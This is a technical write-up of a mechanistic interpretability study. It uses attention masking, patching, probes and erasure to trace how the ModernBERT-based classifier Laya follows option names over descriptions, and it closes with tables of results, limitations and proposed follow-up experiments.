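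In the table, "readable" means that a probe finds the variable at the key position. The mask counts as harmful only if it does more damage than matched controls. Erasure removes the variable at the key position. A new probe confirms that the variable is gone, and erasing random directions serves as a control. Patching restores only the variable's directions at the query position after masking. A dash means the test does not apply, either because there is no known direction to erase or restore, or because the mask did no damage.

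Darade and Thorat's quotient comes closest to the fourth row, though it was tested with a swap instead of an erasure. Depth in the bracket models would also belong there if completely erasing it at the input to layer 1 had no effect, but no one has run that test yet.

| Readable | Mask hurts | Erasure hurts | Patching restores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model needs the variable at the key position, and the masked edge very probably carries it |
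| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The model needs the variable, but the edge also carries something else that it needs, or carries the variable in a different form |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The variable is sufficient, but other content can replace it; check for an inactive pathway |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The model needs the edge for something other than this variable |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | The model needs the variable but can get it through other edges, such as those to a relay position |
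| Yes | No | No | – | There is no evidence that the model needs the variable at this position; it may have another copy |
| No | Yes | – | – | The model needs the edge, which may carry another variable or a code that the probe cannot read |
| No | No | – | – | There is no evidence for either the representation or the need for the edge |

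## A complete study: how a classifier reads option names

Laya is a classifier that answers a question about a text by choosing among options. The user gives each option a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description of when to choose it. When the two conflict, Laya tends to choose by the name. *Deneb-Vritra*, by Khan, Akhil and Shaik of Intel, used attention masking to find where in the network the name affects the decision, and what changes when the model is trained to ignore it.

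Two earlier studies had shown that option names affect Laya's answers, but neither looked inside the network. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the names "yes" and "no" between their descriptions in 1,200 questions. Laya then chose a different description 76.9% of the time, compared with 6.5% when the names were "0" and "1". In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) traced the problem to the input format. Laya's code writes each option into the input as a name followed by its description, while a similar classifier, VON, receives only the descriptions. Removing the names from Laya's input made its answers independent of them, and adding names to VON's input made VON follow them too.

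Laya has 421 million parameters and builds on ModernBERT, an encoder in which each position can attend to both earlier and later tokens. It has 28 layers, numbered from 0, with 16 heads each. A special token called the marker precedes each option. The model computes one score from the state at each marker and picks the highest-scoring option, so the markers are the natural query positions to mask.

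### The conflict test

In ordinary questions, the correct option has both the right name and the right description, so accuracy can't show which one the model used. Laya is almost as accurate with either one alone. In a version that Khan and colleagues fine-tuned, deleting every description lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and replacing the names with letters lowered it by 1.2.

They separated the two by moving each name to the next option's description and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose a customer complains about being charged twice, and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the move, the option described as invoices and payments is named "other", and the one described as faults is named "billing". A model that follows descriptions answers "other", so an answer of "billing" means the model took the name shortcut. The shortcut rate is the share of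 questions on which the model picks the option that now has the correct name.

The table gives results in per cent for 951 questions. The name-randomised model had the same training as the fine-tuned one, plus altered copies of 30% of the questions. Some copies had neutral names, and others had names moved onto the wrong descriptions.

| Model | Correct with original names | Follows description after the move | Follows name after the move |
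|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.9 | 29.8 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4 | 33.1 | 58.8 |
| Name-randomised | 87.5 | 82.0 | 10.9 |

Training only on copies with neutral names did not teach the model to follow descriptions. It still took the shortcut on 51.6% of questions, compared with 6.8% for a version trained only on misplaced names.

### Edges, windows and controls

Each question asked which department should handle a message, what its topic is, which hardware failure it describes, or whether its sentiment is positive. Khan and colleagues masked attention on 80 questions of each of the four types. The fine-tuned model's shortcut rate on these 320 questions was 66.9%. This was higher than in the full set because sentiment questions, where the model followed the option name 93.7% of the time, made up a larger share.

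The main mask stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name. A second mask stopped the marker from attending to its own option's description. Control masks blocked attention from the marker to the question, the text or the other options, or attention between names and descriptions. Each mask covered all heads, either in all 28 layers or in a four-layer window that moved two layers at a time. The study used department and topic questions to select components, and failure and sentiment questions to test them.

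The fine-tuned model had seen all four types in training, so its results on the two held-out types test only whether the chosen components carry over to them. Khan and colleagues therefore also trained two models without those types, one plain and one name-randomised.

### What the masks changed

The table gives results in per cent for the fine-tuned model.

| Edges masked from each marker | Layers | Shortcut, selection types | Shortcut, held-out types | Correct with original names |
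|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.8 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| To its name | 12–15 | 48.1 | 65.0 | 90.6 |
| To its name | 14–17 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| To its name | 16–19 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 90.0 |
| To its name | 18–21 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 90.3 |
| To its name | All | 5.6 | 1.9 | 90.6 |
| To its description | 14–17 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| To the question | 14–17 | 58.1 | 75.0 | 90.9 |
| To other options | 14–17 | 61.9 | 71.9 | 90.3 |
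| To the text | 14–17 | 58.8 | 76.2 | 90.3 |

Masking the name edges in layers 14 to 17 lowered the shortcut rate over all 320 questions from 66.9% to 16.2%. On the held-out types, the share of answers that followed the description rose from 23.1% to 77.5%. Random guessing would give about 27%, so this rise is good evidence that the mask did more than damage the model. Accuracy with the original names stayed at 90% because the description was enough to answer those questions.

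The controls are stronger than masking random edges would have been. In the middle layers, markers gave about 27% of their attention on average to the question's tokens, while they gave their own names only about 12% even in the layers where that share was highest. Masking the question therefore redistributed more attention overall, but it had almost no effect on the shortcut. This comparison doesn't hold in every head, since one head in layer 16 puts 75% of its attention on the name.

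Most of the effect comes from layer 16. Masking it alone lowered the shortcut rate by 41.2 points, compared with 50.7 for masking layers 14 to 17. Both effective windows include layers 16 and 17, and the neighbouring windows that miss them have much less effect. Khan and colleagues say that the model reads the name redundantly across several layers, but if the layers could fully replace one another, masking layer 16 alone would have changed little.

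Masking attention from the markers to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%, although the model can't classify a text without using it. Khan and colleagues say the option's own tokens attend to the text and relay information from it to the markers. Information may also pass through two extra attention layers between the encoder and the scores, which this mask did not cover. Skipping those layers without any mask lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but either route might compensate for the loss of the other. Masking attention to the text and skipping the extra layers in the same run would test this.

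### No single head, and a change at layer 16

Khan and colleagues also replaced the output of each of the 448 heads, one at a time, with its average output. Replacing a single head's output lowered the shortcut rate by at most 8.8 points, or seven of the 80 questions used for the ranking. The ten most influential heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect. Removing all ten lowered the shortcut rate on the held-out types only from 75.0% to 66.9%.

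Removing more heads damaged the model. Removing the top 80 reduced the shortcut to 29.4%, but it also reduced accuracy with the original names to 41.9%. The four-layer mask affected 64 heads and left accuracy intact, because it blocked only those heads' edges from markers to names.

Ranking heads by the effect of removing them doesn't identify the ones that read names. The head that attends most to names isn't among the 20 most influential, and the second most influential head barely attends to them. Across all heads, attention to the name had no correlation with the effect of removal (0.01). A head can matter because it prepares information that the marker reads later, so the effect of removing whole heads is weak evidence of how many carry the name to the marker.

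Patching gave clearer evidence. Khan and colleagues ran each question with its original names and with the moved names, then copied states from the first run into the second. With $m$ for the margin between the correct option and its best competitor, they measured

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{moved}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{moved}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch completely undid the effect of moving the names. These are the values on the held-out types.

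| States copied | After layer 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

On the selection types, copying the markers after layer 16 restored 0.90. Copying them before layer 13 restored almost nothing, because the markers then read the misplaced names again. Correcting the names works only in early layers, before the markers have read them. The sharp change at layer 16 agrees with the single-layer mask. It is more informative than the full restoration near the end, which is expected because the scores come from the markers.

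The marker may be collecting something like "this name fits" there, rather than the name itself. That could happen if the name's tokens have already attended to the text. A probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0. But a probe for whether the option had the correct name for the text did clearly better than one for the correct description only from layer 16. To test what the edge carries, an experimenter could leave it open and replace the keys and values at the name's tokens with those from a different text with the same options. If the edge carries only the name, the answer should stay the same.

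### A name that the model reads and outvotes

The models trained to ignore misplaced names seldom took the shortcut, which could mean that they no longer read the name. Khan and colleagues tested this by masking the descriptions instead. The table gives shortcut rates in per cent on the 320 questions, with masks in layers 14 to 17.

| Model | No mask | Name edges masked | Description edges masked |
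|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54.1 | 28.1 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 66.9 | 16.2 | 86.2 |
| Name-randomised | 11.2 | 4.7 | 55.9 |
| Fine-tuned without the held-out types | 64.4 | 17.5 | 75.6 |
| Name-randomised without the held-out types | 15.9 | 8.4 | 58.1 |

With the description edges masked, the two name-randomised models followed the name on 56 to 58% of questions, about as often as the released model did with no mask. A damaged model answering at random would pick the option with the correct name about 24% of the time.

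An option's name can affect the scores even when the description determines the answer. Suppose the right description adds 5 to one option's score and the right name adds 2 to another's. The model picks the first option by a margin of 3. Masking the name widens the margin to 5 and leaves the answer unchanged. Masking the description leaves the second option ahead by 2, so the model picks the option with the right name.

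The model might instead have used the name only when the description was missing. The third column of the table is evidence against this, since masking the name edges lowered the shortcut rate from 11.2% to 4.7% while the description was still available. Some of the intact model's answers therefore depended on the name. A change in the margin on the remaining questions would show that the name also influenced answers it didn't determine.

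The name-randomised model can also answer from names alone. When Khan and colleagues deleted all the descriptions and kept the original names, the model answered 83.0% of the 951 questions correctly. Masking the name edges in layers 14 to 17 then lowered its accuracy to 24.8%, which is about chance. The plain fine-tuned model still scored 61.5% under the same mask, so it must get some information about the name at other layers. That information rarely outweighs a conflicting description, but it is often enough to answer correctly when there is no description.

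Unchanged accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a representation is unused. With the original names, masking the name edges lowered the name-randomised model's accuracy only from 90.3% to 89.7%. This supports the claim that the model doesn't need the name when a correct description is present. To call the name unused, an experimenter would also have to show that masking it leaves the margin unchanged and that the name has no influence when the competing information is absent. Mueller points out that removing known causes can reveal others they had been hiding, and here masking the description revealed the name's influence.

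The difference matters because an outweighed shortcut can return when the competing signal is weaker. The name-randomised model trained on only two question types took the shortcut on 9.2% of questions of those types, but on 27.3% of questions of types it had never seen. This increase would make sense if the model used unfamiliar descriptions less, though the result doesn't prove that it does. Masking the description edges by degrees would show how much of that signal the model can lose before it follows the name instead.

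The study lacks a control that masks the name and description edges together. If the name edges cause the shortcut to return, masking them as well should remove it again. The run with deleted descriptions comes close to this test, but it changes the input. The result is also based on only two models. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which merges models from the same training recipes, lists three training runs of the name-randomised version, so researchers could repeat the test without training new models.

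### Nine failed predictions

Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions before running the experiments, and nine failed. They had expected the marker to read the name in layers 0 to 7, but masking there changed the shortcut rate by at most 0.6 points. They had also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the summed effect, and accuracy to fall by more than 30 points without the two extra attention layers.

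These failed predictions are evidence against Khan and colleagues' initial picture of the network, but not against their measurements. The failures counted also include a prediction about erasure that the experiment was too weak to test, and one that combined several claims and failed because a signal appeared at layer 16 instead of layer 12. They acknowledge that no third party time-stamped the predictions.

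The failures make the location of the reading layers an exploratory result, found by trying 13 windows. Picking the best window probably didn't exaggerate the effect much, because the effect is very large, appears in two overlapping windows and carries over to the held-out types. However, those types came from the same text generator and were part of the same sweep.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides a template for a confirmatory run. The experimenters chose four attention edges on two splits of the data, then tested the same four on eight new splits. The chosen set had a larger effect than 99.6% of 1,000 random sets of four edges. For Laya, the equivalent would be to fix layers 14 to 17 and the name edges, then test them on newly written question types, with control edges matched on attention in each head.

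### An erasure test that changed nothing

Khan and colleagues also tried to erase the information about the correct name. They trained probes on the marker states and removed the probe's direction in windows of four layers. The shortcut rate stayed at exactly 75.0% in every window. They rightly draw no conclusion from this about whether the model uses the direction, because the edit was too weak to matter. It changed the score gap between the two competing options by only 0.11 on average, while the gap's standard deviation across questions was 18.0. Removing a random direction changed the gap more, by 0.20.

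They suspect that the probe had picked directions in which the states hardly vary, as the distance probe in the bracket models may have done. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why this can happen. For a probe fitted by linear regression to $n$ examples, the weight on each principal direction of the activations is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $c$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction with covariance 2 and variance 4 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. The probe then points mostly along the second direction, where erasing changes almost nothing. If $\lambda/n$ is 1, the weights become 0.4 and 0.001.

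Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with probes for a person's year of birth. Exchanging two people's values along an unpenalised probe's direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as without the exchange. With the penalty that worked best for such exchanges, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from distributed alignment search (DAS). Laya's probes did have a penalty, but it may have been too small, or one direction may have held too little of the information.

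A better erasure test would choose the penalty by its effect on answers to the selection types, or use DAS, and then test the direction on the held-out types. It should also erase the information from the name's tokens, since the marker can read it from them again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that LEACE made a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent unreadable to a new linear probe, but that one attention step later it was nearly as readable as before. In Laya, the erasure would therefore have to cover every layer in which the marker reads the name, and a new probe would be needed after each one.

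### Synthetic questions and one architecture

A language model wrote all the texts in the Laya study and labelled them in a second pass without seeing the intended answers. Khan and colleagues dropped every text whose label did not match the intended answer. A different model agreed with 94 to 99% of the remaining labels, so labelling errors are probably not a serious problem. However, dropping the mismatches may have left mostly easy texts.

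The shortcut also occurs outside synthetic data. On 833 questions from three public language tasks, Azizi and colleagues found that the released model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 12.4% when names contradicted descriptions. It is unknown whether the model reads names at the same layers on these questions, but applying the same masks to them would be a simple test. Longer texts need a separate test because two-thirds of Laya's layers, including 16 and 17, let each position attend to only 64 tokens on either side. This window covers most of an average input of 101 tokens but would leave out much of a long document.

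All five masked models are versions of Laya, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other classifiers. VON with names added to its input is a good first candidate for replication, because its accuracy falls from 85.7% to 22.8% when names and descriptions conflict. It was trained separately, but like Laya it builds on ModernBERT. Open-Jev, which Sun and colleagues tested, uses a different encoder and averages over all of an option's tokens instead of reading a marker. Testing it would require leaving the name's tokens out of the average and stopping the description's tokens from attending to them.

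| Conclusion | How well it stands | Most useful next run |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut depends on the marker's edges to the name around layers 14 to 19 | Well supported for Laya on short texts | The same mask, fixed in advance, on public tasks |
| Many heads share the reading of the name | Plausible but weakly tested | Mask the name edges in one head, then in growing groups of heads |
| The marker has most of what it needs from the name by layer 16 or 17 | Well supported | Replace the name tokens' content with that from another text |
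| Name-randomised models still read the name | Well supported in two models | Mask name and description edges together, in more training runs |
| The name's influence runs along the probe's direction | Undecided | Erase directions chosen for their effect on answers |
| Other classifiers read names in the same way | Untested | The same masks on VON with names added |
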